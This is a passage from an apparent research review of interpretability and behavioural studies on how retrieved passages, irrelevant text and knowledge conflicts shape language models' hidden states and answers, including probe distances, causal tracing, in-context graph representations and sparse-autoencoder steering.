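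Others had already found that tuning can hurt a model that answers from retrieved text. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) compared base and tuned versions of four small models and found the base versions about 20 per cent more accurate on average. With one retrieved passage, the base Llama 2 7B answered 56 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly, while the tuned version answered 33 per cent, or 23 per cent with its chat template. Cheng and colleagues found in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that six models disregarded their stored answers in over 60 per cent of cases when the prompt contained other text, relevant or not.

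How often a model refuses also depends on the instructions in the prompt. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested models with a passage that did not apply to the question. Instructing them to answer only from applicable text, and to abstain if there was none, raised refusals from 12 to 78 per cent and cut correct answers from 57 to 7 per cent. A figure such as Gemma's 97.6 per cent therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and it may soon be out of date. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that instruction tuning made the smaller Gemma models it tested more accurate but also more likely to choose "Unknown" for answerable questions. The gap between tuned and untuned versions closed in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

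### Relevant text and a small shift

The argument rests mainly on the second observation, that in plots of the final layer, the states for questions with a relevant passage overlapped with the states for the same questions alone. Probes could still tell the two conditions apart almost perfectly, so the passage had changed the states consistently. But the change was small, with an average distance on TriviaQA of 0.43 in Llama4, 0.31 in Gemma and 0.25 in Qwen.

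"Small" here means small compared with the shift for random text. On TriviaQA, the distance for relevant text was 40 to 61 per cent of the distance for random text. For Llama4 on PopQA, the distances were 0.53 and 0.75 respectively, a ratio of 71 per cent. If the large shift for random text is partly a shift towards refusing, almost any passage that lets the model answer would look close to the no-context state by comparison.

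Yeh and Li's probe results give one distance per model and collection, so they don't show whether relevant text moved the state more on hard questions, as Yeh and Li had expected. Gemma's distances rise with the proportion of hard questions in the three factual collections, from 0.31 on TriviaQA (25 per cent hard) to 0.37 on NQ (42 per cent) and 0.41 on PopQA (67 per cent), which would fit that expectation. But Llama4's distances for the same three collections are 0.43, 0.40 and 0.53, which don't rise consistently, and the collections differ in many ways besides difficulty.

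If a relevant passage confirms what the model holds, it should make the model more confident. Yeh and Li tested this on the questions that a model answered correctly both alone and with a relevant passage. Their score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer $\hat{y}$:

$$s = \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|} \sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \log p(\hat{y}_t \mid \text{prompt}, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

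A higher score means more confidence. They computed the score for both prompts and used a paired one-tailed *t*-test to check whether the passage raised it.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 3.12 | −1.79 | −1.27 | 14.38 |
| Llama4-17B | 5.36 | −2.85 | 2.14 | 8.45 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.53 | 0.97 | −0.66 | 12.22 |

The table gives the *t* values. The increase was significant in seven of the twelve cases: TriviaQA and StrategyQA in all three models, and PopQA in Llama4. On NQ it was not significant in any model, and Llama4's confidence fell with the passage by enough that a test for a decrease would have been significant. Yeh and Li conclude that relevant passages help to increase confidence, which holds for TriviaQA and StrategyQA but is too strong for PopQA and NQ.

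The score has a weakness because the model may word its answer differently when it has a passage, and then the two averages cover different tokens. A model that repeats a phrase from the passage could score higher simply because copied words are easy to predict.

### One relevant passage among several

Search systems usually return a mixture of passages. For their third observation, Yeh and Li combined one relevant passage with distracting or random ones. The final states stayed close to those for the relevant passage alone. On the three factual collections, probes had to tell the relevant passage alone from the same passage with distracting ones, and their accuracy was only 0.46 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance if the groups are of equal size.

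StrategyQA is an exception that the paper doesn't discuss alongside the general result. The probe's accuracy there was 0.98 for Gemma and 0.93 for Llama4, so the extra passages consistently changed the hidden state in these two models, though the distances were small (0.26 and 0.18). For Qwen, the probe's accuracy was 0.51.

The answers were fairly steady too. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four collections with equal weight.

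| Model | Easy: relevant alone | Easy: with distracting | Easy: with random | Hard: relevant alone | Hard: with distracting | Hard: with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 83 | 76 | 77 | 61 | 48 | 52 |
| Llama4-17B | 86 | 82 | 86 | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91 | 86 | 91 | 64 | 49 | 66 |

A relevant passage clearly prevents the refusals that random text causes on its own. In Llama4 and Qwen, adding random passages to a relevant one did not lower accuracy on average. Adding distracting passages lowered it by an average of about 14 points on hard questions and 5 or 6 on easy ones. The largest drop was on Qwen's hard PopQA questions, from 81.0 to 57.1 per cent correct. Yeh and Li's description of performance as largely preserved therefore fits the easy questions much better than the hard ones, where the model depends on the passage.

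Random passages even raised accuracy in eight of the 24 combinations of model, collection and difficulty. The biggest gain was again on Qwen's hard PopQA questions, from 81.0 to 93.8 per cent, but this was based on at most 48 questions. An earlier paper, *The Power of Noise*, reported gains of up to about 35 per cent from random documents. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced that effect in *The Powerless Noise* under the original conditions, including a 15-token limit on answers. When they used chat templates, a less restrictive instruction and a 100-token limit, the effect weakened or vanished in most of the newer models. Much of the original gain came from answers that were malformed or cut short by the limit. Small improvements from random text are therefore weak evidence of a general benefit.

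Yeh and Li conclude from their third observation that developers can retrieve more passages and filter them less, provided that at least one is likely to be relevant. To test this, they gave the models all 20 retrieved passages. Compared with a single relevant passage, this raised accuracy on easy NQ questions by 5 to 9 points in all three models, but lowered it on hard questions from NQ and PopQA by 1 to 23 points. A developer who uses retrieval mainly for questions that the model can't answer unaided would still have good reason to filter.

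### How the states separate and converge

The other two observations concern how the hidden state changes across layers, and the main example is Llama4 on TriviaQA. At layer 12, the states for relevant, distracting and random passages largely overlap. By layer 23, the states for random passages have formed a separate cluster. The states for relevant and distracting passages stay mixed until about layer 35, and even in the final layer they are only partly separated.

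This order makes sense because a model needs only the topics to recognise that a text about film casting has nothing to do with a guitar at Monterey. It has to work out what the question asks and whether the playlist notes supply it to see that they don't answer the question. Yeh and Li suggest that this also requires comparison with the model's stored knowledge. Their probes support the early overlap best in Gemma, where accuracy at distinguishing relevant from random passages in an early layer was 0.49 to 0.63. In Qwen it was 0.64 to 0.77, so some of the difference was already present in that layer.

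In those early layers, the hidden states without context are far from all the states with a passage. Adding any text at all may explain much of this gap. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) added padding of the same length as a useful prompt and found that the padding also shifted the hidden states substantially. In early layers, most of the shift was common to all examples, whether or not the added text was useful.

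The fifth observation is that the gap later closes for relevant passages. In Llama4, the states with a relevant passage move towards the no-context states after layer 35 and are close to them by layer 46. The table gives a rough measure of this based on the probes, showing the average distance between relevant text and no passage in a middle layer and in the final layer.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA | StrategyQA |
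|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.54 → 0.31 | 0.56 → 0.37 | 0.73 → 0.41 | 0.57 → 0.40 |
| Llama4-17B | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.44 → 0.25 | 0.48 → 0.28 | 0.59 → 0.31 | 0.50 → 0.24 |

The distance fell in all twelve cases, by 30 to 52 per cent in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama4, the model in the main illustration, it fell by 25 per cent on TriviaQA and by 4 to 13 per cent elsewhere. However, Yeh and Li trained a separate probe for each comparison, so distances from different layers are not quite on the same scale.

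The plots for the base versions of Gemma and Llama4 show the same late return. Yeh and Li infer that it is more likely a property of transformer decoders than a product of instruction tuning. Its presence in two base models makes it reasonable to doubt that instruction tuning is the cause. It doesn't establish that the return is a property of transformer decoders, since both models also learned from similar kinds of text and the study doesn't identify which blocks cause the return.

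### Easy answers and hard questions

Yeh and Li interpret the late return as stored knowledge becoming more dominant. On their account, the middle layers hold the information from the passage, and the last layers reconcile it with what the model already knows, giving more weight to the stored knowledge. This weighting removes noise and steadies the answer when the two agree, but if the stored knowledge is missing or wrong, it reduces the passage's influence when the passage is most needed, so retrieval helps less than it could.

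This view fits the easy questions well. A model that can name Hendrix without the passage needs little from it, and a final hidden state close to the no-context state will produce the same name. But closeness alone doesn't prove that the name came from the weights.

The hard questions fit this view less well because, by definition, the models got them wrong without a passage. With a single relevant passage, the tuned models correctly answered between 62 and 81 per cent of the hard questions in the three factual collections. In most of these cases the passage must have changed the answer, and the last layers did not undo the change, so "confirmation" is the wrong word. Yeh and Li limit their claim, saying that relevant text acts as confirmation especially on easy queries.

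The account might explain the remaining errors. On hard TriviaQA questions, the tuned Gemma gave a wrong answer 27.8 per cent of the time even though the passage contained or supported the right one. If late layers had restored the stored answer, these errors should often match the answer the model gives without a passage. The percentages alone don't show whether they do. A model might also have misread the passage or failed to combine it with another fact. On StrategyQA, where the passage often supplies only one step of the reasoning, the models answered only 35 to 44 per cent of the hard questions correctly. That is worse than guessing, and it could mean either that the models kept their first answer or that one passage gave too little information.

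A related test in fact-checking removes evidence instead of adding it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a document supports or refutes a claim and to cite the relevant sentences. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this over several rounds. A model that relied on the document should have switched to "not enough information". On the FEVER collection of claims, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 56 per cent of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 32 per cent after the last. Some of this persistence may come from supporting sentences the model had not cited, but much of it probably comes from stored knowledge.

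Deng and colleagues also recorded the final-layer state at the last prompt token, as Yeh and Li did. They measured whether the deletions moved it towards the state for the claim without any document:

$$\cos(h_r - h_{\text{full}},\; h_{\text{none}} - h_{\text{full}})$$

Here $h_{\text{full}}$ is the state with the whole document, $h_r$ the state after $r$ rounds of deletion, and $h_{\text{none}}$ the state without a document. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, this cosine rose from 0.427 to 0.456 as more of the evidence was deleted. It also rose on FEVER and on a set of claims about Covid. They interpret the rise as a return to stored knowledge, which would agree with Yeh and Li's account.

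The evidence is weaker than it looks because both differences start from $h_{\text{full}}$, so even three unrelated states of equal length would give a cosine of about 0.5. Only the increase is informative, and on SciFact it is small. Some increase is also likely whatever the model relies on, because a prompt with fewer sentences of evidence is more like a prompt with none. The two prompts also had different instructions. The instructions in one were to judge strictly by the evidence, and in the other to use general knowledge.

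The same study also bears on whether reliance on stored knowledge is built into the architecture. Deng and colleagues trained a model on pairs of documents, one with the evidence and one without, and taught it to abstain when the evidence was missing. On FEVER, the model's accuracy was 96 per cent with the full document, and it lost 99 per cent of that accuracy after the first deletion, as it should. On SciFact, the cosine stayed nearly flat, at about 0.43. Ordinary fine-tuning on complete documents had the opposite effect on behaviour, and the resulting model kept 89 per cent of its accuracy after the first deletion. Training can evidently change how far a model's answer depends on the text, whatever the last layers do by default.

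### The choice of a single token

The restriction to the last prompt token matters most for instruction-tuned models, which often don't start with the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of a question about who played the Penguin in the television series *Batman*. The base Llama 2 correctly answered "Burgess Meredith". The tuned version began with "Based on the provided documents" and then named Danny DeVito, who played the part in a film. The last prompt token directly determines only the word "Based". The model chooses between the two actors several tokens later, when it can attend to the passage again.

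## The view that supplied text takes over from stored recall

The small shifts that Yeh and Li found for relevant text leave open whether a model recalled its answer or copied it. Three groups studied this question in 2024 and concluded that models mostly copy. The best evidence is that models tended to follow the text even on facts they could state without it, including when the text was false.

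### The question's subject loses its influence

In June 2024, Wadhwa and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. They used 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Eavan Boland was born in", which the model should complete with "Dublin". For each statement, GPT-4 wrote five segments of about 20 words, and a script checked that the answer appeared in them exactly once. For Boland, the first segment gives her birthplace and the others describe her education and work. The researchers compared each statement alone with the same statement preceded by its five segments.

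Their first method was *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate stored facts. It takes three runs. The first is a normal run, in which the researchers save the internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of some tokens, which lowers the probability of the answer. The third has the same noise, but they restore one of the saved vectors. The *indirect effect* of that vector is the probability it brings back:

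$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{answer})$$

In Llama 2, the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject (here the end of "Boland") had an average effect of 0.2 without the supplied text and 0.0375 with it, on a sample of 50 statements.

The second method measures how much attention carries from position $j$ to the last token $i$. It adds up what all the heads in a layer bring over and takes the length of the result:

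$$c_{ij} = \Big\| \sum_{h} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W^{h}_{OV} \Big\|$$

About 70 per cent of the layers contributed almost nothing, so Wadhwa and colleagues averaged only the top 5 per cent of the values. Their third method was attention blocking.

| Measure | Llama 2, no text | Llama 2, with text | Phi-2, no text | Phi-2, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention contribution of the question's subject | 9.0 | 5.6 | 72.6 | 10.7 |
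| Attention contribution of the answer in the text | – | 7.1 | – | 20.9 |
| Fall in the answer's probability after blocking the subject | 95% | under 5% | about 60% | under 5% |
| Fall in the answer's probability after blocking the answer in the text | – | up to 20% | – | up to 25% |

Blocking the last token's attention to "Eavan Boland" makes Llama 2 almost completely lose the answer when the text is absent, but has little effect when the text is supplied. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the last token uses information only from the text, not from the subject.

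The sizes of these effects are uncertain. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, October 2024), by an overlapping team, reports different figures for the same models and statements. The indirect effect at the subject fell about tenfold in Llama 2 and 35-fold in Phi-2, compared with fivefold in the June paper. The losses from blocking the subject *without* text were 20 and 25 per cent, compared with 95 and about 60 per cent in the June paper. In both papers, the subject matters much less when the text is present.

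### A different route to the same answer

The results show that the last token gets its information by a different route when the model is given text to read. They don't show that the stored fact is gone, or even that the model has stopped recalling it.

Some of the difference may come from the models following an instruction in the prompt, although neither had much training in following instructions. The prompt with context included an instruction, placed before the unfinished statement, to use the context "and not prior knowledge". The question-only prompt had no such instruction.

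Wadhwa and colleagues also applied the noise differently, corrupting only the subject in the runs without text but both the subject and the entire context in the runs with text. Restoring one vector at "Boland" in the runs with text leaves about a hundred corrupted words that the last token can still attend to. A small recovery there may mean that the remaining damage was too great for one vector to repair.

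Blocking avoids this problem but leaves other routes open. The segments about Boland also contain her name, so the model could recall Dublin at that earlier mention and pass it on. Blocking the word "Dublin" in the text removes at most a quarter of the answer's probability, so the answer keeps most of its probability when either route is blocked alone. The remaining probability may come from neighbouring tokens that already carry information from "Dublin", from recall, or from both. To separate these, a researcher would have to block both routes in the same run.

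The word "solely" in the conclusion is also too strong, because in Llama 2 the subject's attention contribution is still 79 per cent as large as that of the answer in the text.

### Swapped answers in Atlas

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, separated copying from recall by using text that conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. They studied Atlas, a model trained together with a search system. Its encoder network reads the question and the text, and its decoder network writes the answer.

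They took questions from PopQA and a similar collection and kept only those that Atlas answered correctly both with and without text. The text was a single sentence built from a template, such as "The capital of Sweden is Stockholm." They then replaced the true answer with another of the same type, such as "Milan", and measured

$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{swapped answer})}{P(\text{true answer})}$$

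The *total effect* of the swap is the difference between $Y$ with the altered sentence and $Y$ with the original one. The effect is large if Atlas copies from the sentence and small if it answers from memory.

Atlas usually copied its answer from the supplied text. Farahani and Johansson grouped the cases by whether the model kept the true answer, and the effects in the two groups differed by almost one standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.99). This difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because they grouped the cases by the same outcome that the effect measures. Better evidence is that the distribution of effects across all cases resembled the distribution for cases where Atlas copied.

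A set of sentences that they tried with the question "What is the capital of Sweden?" gives a better idea of how the model behaves:

| Claim in the sentence, always dated to 1634 | Atlas's answer (probability) |
|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's official capital | Stockholm (0.84) |
| Milan became Sweden's official capital | Milan (0.95) |
| Milan became well known in Sweden | Milan (0.98) |
| Milan has been the capital, with no country named | Stockholm (0.51) |
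| Milan became well known, with no country named | Stockholm (0.67) |
| Milan became Italy's official capital | Stockholm (0.64) |

Atlas replaced its correct answer, Stockholm, with a false one, as the takeover view predicts. But it answered Stockholm again once the supplied sentence no longer mentioned Sweden. The stored answer was still available, and the wording of the text determined whether the model used it.

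Farahani and Johansson explain this as a relevance check followed by copying. They tested this by keeping the swapped answer in the sentence and adding noise either to the subject ("Sweden") or to the words for the relation ("the capital of"). Both kinds of noise made Atlas less likely to copy, by nearly the same amount (*d* of 0.07). When they restored single vectors, those at the subject and the relation mattered in the early layers, and those at the swapped name in later ones. The check seems crude, since a sentence about Milan becoming well known in Sweden passed it with a probability of 0.98. But that is one example, and the averages suggest that the relation counts about as much as the subject.

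To find which blocks do the copying, Farahani and Johansson restored a vector at the swapped name while holding either the feed-forward outputs or the attention outputs at their corrupted values. Holding the feed-forward outputs did more to stop the copying, especially in the middle layers. They suggest that the feed-forward blocks translate the name into a form the decoder can use. This result may not carry over to decoder-only models, which have no such step. The relevance check may not carry over either, because Atlas saw good and bad search results in training and had to learn when to ignore them. Farahani and Johansson say that models without such training may behave differently.

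### Knowledge that models stop using

Cheng and colleagues tested more typical models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2-7B and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. They examined only the models' answers, not their hidden states. The multiple-choice questions included an "unknown" option and covered biology, general facts and common sense. All of them drew on facts that the model could supply on its own.

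Unlike Wadhwa and colleagues, they encouraged the models to use stored knowledge. Their neutral instruction was to combine the given information with the model's own knowledge. A stronger one, "Trust Yourself", was to rely on that knowledge if the text was insufficient or conflicted with it. The strongest, "Speak Out Loud", was to write down that knowledge before answering.

For conflicts, they counted how often the model gave its stored answer ($f_{pk}$) and how often it gave the one in the text ($f_{ck}$), and computed the share

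$$M_R = \frac{f_{pk}}{f_{pk} + f_{ck}}$$

With the neutral instruction, most models other than o1 kept their stored answer in 10 per cent of conflicts or fewer. "Trust Yourself" roughly doubled that share and "Speak Out Loud" raised it further, but the share seldom passed 60 per cent on biology and general facts.

A model that follows a false passage may be treating it as an update. That explanation does not apply when the text is irrelevant. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model chose "unknown" for facts from PopQA after reading one to four irrelevant documents.

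| Model | Neutral | Trust Yourself | Speak Out Loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 17.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 55.1 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 50.4 | 23.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2-7B | 80.6 | 41.8 | 4.6 |

When given irrelevant text, five of the six models replied that they did not know the answer to about half or more of the questions they could otherwise answer. The stronger instructions, which contain no facts, almost eliminated these replies, and most models then answered about 80 per cent of the questions correctly. The irrelevant text had therefore often kept the models from using their knowledge, but had not removed it.

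Complementary text, which supplies half of what the answer needs, can do similar harm. On biology questions of this type, Llama 3.1-70B chose "unknown" 24 per cent of the time with no text, 63 per cent with half the information, and almost never with both halves. Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which the text had turned a correct answer into a failure. In 93.5 per cent of them, the model relied on the text and the answer options and said it lacked the information. However, the results without text don't purely measure memory, because the questions were about invented species and a model can sometimes guess a species' properties from its name.

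Cheng and colleagues suspect that the tendency comes from training after pre-training, where the examples require an answer from either a supplied text or memory, and rarely from both. Yeh and Li's later comparison of base and tuned models partly supports this. It also confirms, on models from 2025, that irrelevant text can stop a tuned model from using its stored knowledge. The behaviour of o1 suggests that long reasoning before answering reduces the problem, so the rates for the other five models may not hold for newer models that reason this way.

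Augenstein, however, notes that several studies found models often ignore supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B kept their stored answer in up to nearly 80 per cent of conflicts about the best-known subjects, almost twice the share for the most obscure ones. Studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model partly because some test famous facts and others test obscure ones.

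### Text that rearranges representations

The most far-reaching version of the view is that a long enough text changes what words mean inside the model. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving one step up, down, left or right at a time, and wrote down each word they reached. Llama-3.1-8B received only this list and had to predict the next word. Any grid neighbour of the current word counted as correct.

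Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states at each word's most recent appearances, rather than using the state at the last prompt token, and plotted the averages with PCA. The plot had no visible order after a few words, but after many hundreds the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings suggest, but by about layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their places on the ring.

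To measure the change without relying on plots, they used the *Dirichlet energy*,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first learns the layout and then uses it to predict. They also show mathematically that if a set of states minimizes this energy without collapsing to a point, its first two principal components must draw the graph. In Llama, the actual components matched the predicted ones closely for the grid and the ring, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.95, and less well for a honeycomb pattern, at about 0.75.

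Earlier work had found that models represent the days of the week, which already have a strong order, as a ring. Park and colleagues then shuffled the days, put them on a new ring, and gave the model pairs of new neighbours. The old ring still occupied the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first but quickly stopped doing so, and after more pairs they followed the new order.

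This result limits the view considerably. The text determined the output, but the learned structure remained in the hidden states and was more prominent there than the structure from the text. A researcher who looked only at the first two components would have concluded that the text had changed nothing.

### Whether the new structure does any work

Several groups, including Ransome (2026) in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, have reproduced the grid, but they disagree about whether the model uses it.

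In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues changed the first few principal components of the current word's state to match those of another word, as if moving it to a different place on the graph. On the ring, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new place 61 per cent of the time when they changed two components, and 77 per cent when they changed three. The figure was 20 per cent with no change and 17 per cent with a random change. The components therefore affect the prediction, but Park and colleagues describe the causal relationship as incomplete.

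*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a pair of attention mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours on the grid, so copying gives valid answers without a map of the grid. Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy did not follow the curve they expected if the model needed to see a word only once or twice to predict what comes after it. But a circuit that improves gradually with each repetition would not produce that curve either.

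Arditi tested the explanation by switching off attention heads. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, while switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. The grid still appeared in the plot without the induction heads, so the model can represent the grid and still perform the task poorly. The grid broke down only when Arditi switched off the heads that copy the previous word into each word's state.

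Those heads may produce the grid by accident. In a walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so after many steps the average state of a word contains a little of all its neighbours. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The original vectors $e_i$ formed a shapeless cloud, and after this single step PCA showed a clear grid. The toy model does not explain why the grid in Llama takes so long to appear, since the heads in question are active from the start. Nor does it account for Park and colleagues' success in moving words around the graph.

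Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, both shapes appeared in separate components of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states. They argue that pure copying would have blended the two.

Their causal evidence is uneven. Copying the final position's state from a grid prompt into a ring prompt made the model favour grid neighbours, even for links that had never occurred in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt almost certainly contained those links, and the effect was strongest at layer 30 of 32, where the state is nearly the output. Their steering experiment is more convincing. They added five times the average difference between grid and ring states to the states in new ring prompts. This produced 45 per cent of the full shift towards grid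 neighbours, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. One of their measurements counts against their view. The energy for the ring should fall as the states come to match it, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text grew longer.

If a model has given words a new meaning, it should be able to use that meaning in a different task. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. In one experiment, they placed the walk either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model could continue directly, or in the user's message, where a few template tokens separated the walk from the prediction. The hidden states matched the graph as well or slightly better when the walk was in the user's message, but the models predicted reliably only when it was in their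 own reply.

In another experiment, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two rows down". On the four-by-four grid, the models applied rules like this correctly about 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The same words' hidden states also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations *inert*, meaning that they are present but the model doesn't use them for the task. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

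These experiments show that supplied text can reorganize hidden states on a large scale and can control the output, but that the reorganization does not necessarily cause the control. The takeover view tends to combine these two claims.

### Representations that change over a conversation

Lists of random words are far from normal use. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for similar changes in dialogue, mainly in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes/no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones by the hidden state at "Yes" or "No". To summarize the result for a set of questions, they used the margin

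$$M = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. A negative margin means that the false answers look more "factual" to the probe than the true ones.

Such a probe may detect only which answer the model is supposed to give. When the prompt set up an "opposite day" with examples of reversed answers, the margin did turn negative. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on both normal and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to use a direction that tracked the truth in both.

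Even with this probe, the margin reversed during longer conversations, but only for the subject under discussion. In one conversation, the model's turns praise the spiritual power of chakras and end with a claim to be a god. Gemma answered 77.8 per cent of the questions about chakras correctly before the conversation and none afterwards. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent, so the text had not disturbed stored knowledge as a whole, although accuracy on questions about the model's own identity also fell, from 90 to 63 per cent. Gemma had not written this conversation, which the researchers inserted into the prompt, but a conversation that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect.

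Lampinen and colleagues doubt that the model's knowledge or "beliefs" have changed and suggest that it is playing a role. In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. The earlier representation returned with the next speaker, so the text had not erased it. Science fiction stories on similar themes, clearly presented as fiction, changed the margin much less than the conversations did. But the probe read the states after the answer was already in the prompt, so these swings don't show that the same direction determines what the model will say.

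## The view that both answers remain and a separate signal chooses

Supplied text can control a model's output without destroying the model's stored knowledge. In the scripted argument between two AI systems, for example, Gemma's earlier representation returned when the next speaker's turn began. The third view starts from such cases and holds that the text's answer and the stored answer both remain available to the model, and a separate signal selects one. Most of the evidence comes from knowledge conflicts, because the two answers differ only in those cases.

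### A trace of the conflict in the middle layers

If a hidden state indicates that a passage contradicts the stored answer, the model must have used both by that layer. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for this information in the 32-layer model Llama3-8B. They asked each question alone to find the stored answer, then added a passage that either supported or contradicted it. They trained linear probes to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the vectors at the last prompt token.

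The probes did no better than chance in the early layers. Their accuracy began to rise at about layer 8, peaked at about 90 per cent in layers 13 and 14, and then fell slightly. Probes given only the output of a single attention or feed-forward block did much worse after layer 14, so the later blocks probably add little further information about the conflict.

Another set of probes used only the contradicting passages and predicted which of the two answers the model would give. These probes improved until about layer 16. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model represents the conflict before it selects a source. But the gap is only two or three layers, and the layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the one that determines the answer.

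It is also possible that the first probes detected the editing rather than a conflict. A passage with a false answer edited into it may read oddly regardless of what the model has stored. One could check this by running the same passages through a model that has no stored answers to the questions. If the probes still worked, they would be detecting the editing.

Zhao and colleagues also found that when the model followed the text, the states in layers 20 to 30 were more *skewed*, meaning that a few entries held more of the vector's total size. They do not explain why.

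### Editing the features that go with each source

Much the same group then tried to change the outcome. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few items from a very long list of *features*:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

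Each $f_i$ is a fixed direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the amounts $z_i$ are zero. The researchers picked the features whose amounts were most informative about which answer the model gave in a conflict. They sorted these into text features, which were stronger when the model followed the text, and stored-knowledge features, which were stronger when it gave its stored answer. To push the model towards the stored answer, they subtracted the text features from the state and raised the stored-knowledge features to their usual level. In Gemma2-9B, this involved fewer than 0.05 per cent of the features in six layers.

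On NQ-Swap, a dataset whose passages support an answer other than the true one, Llama3-8B without any edit gave its stored answer in 27 per cent of cases and the passage's answer in 43 per cent. Edits towards stored knowledge raised the share of stored answers to 48 per cent, and edits towards the passage raised the share of passage answers to 78 per cent. So the stored answer was often still available when the unedited model answered from the passage. But even with the edit, the model failed to give the stored answer in just over half of cases, and every other method the researchers tried was also weaker at steering the model towards stored knowledge than towards the passage.

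Subtracting the features of the unwanted source without adding those of the other source reduced accuracy to zero for both answers. If the model had already fully computed the stored answer alongside the text's answer, one might expect it to output the stored answer once the competing features were removed. Either the stored answer needs its own features added, or the subtraction damaged the state too much for the model to produce any answer.

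An edit at layer 15 also affected how well the conflict probes detected that the passage contradicted the model. Detection immediately got worse after a push towards stored knowledge and improved after a push towards the text, although the passage hadn't changed. The "conflict" that these probes detect therefore isn't cleanly separate from the choice of source, but the edit may simply have moved the state along the direction that the probes read.

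### An instruction as a switch

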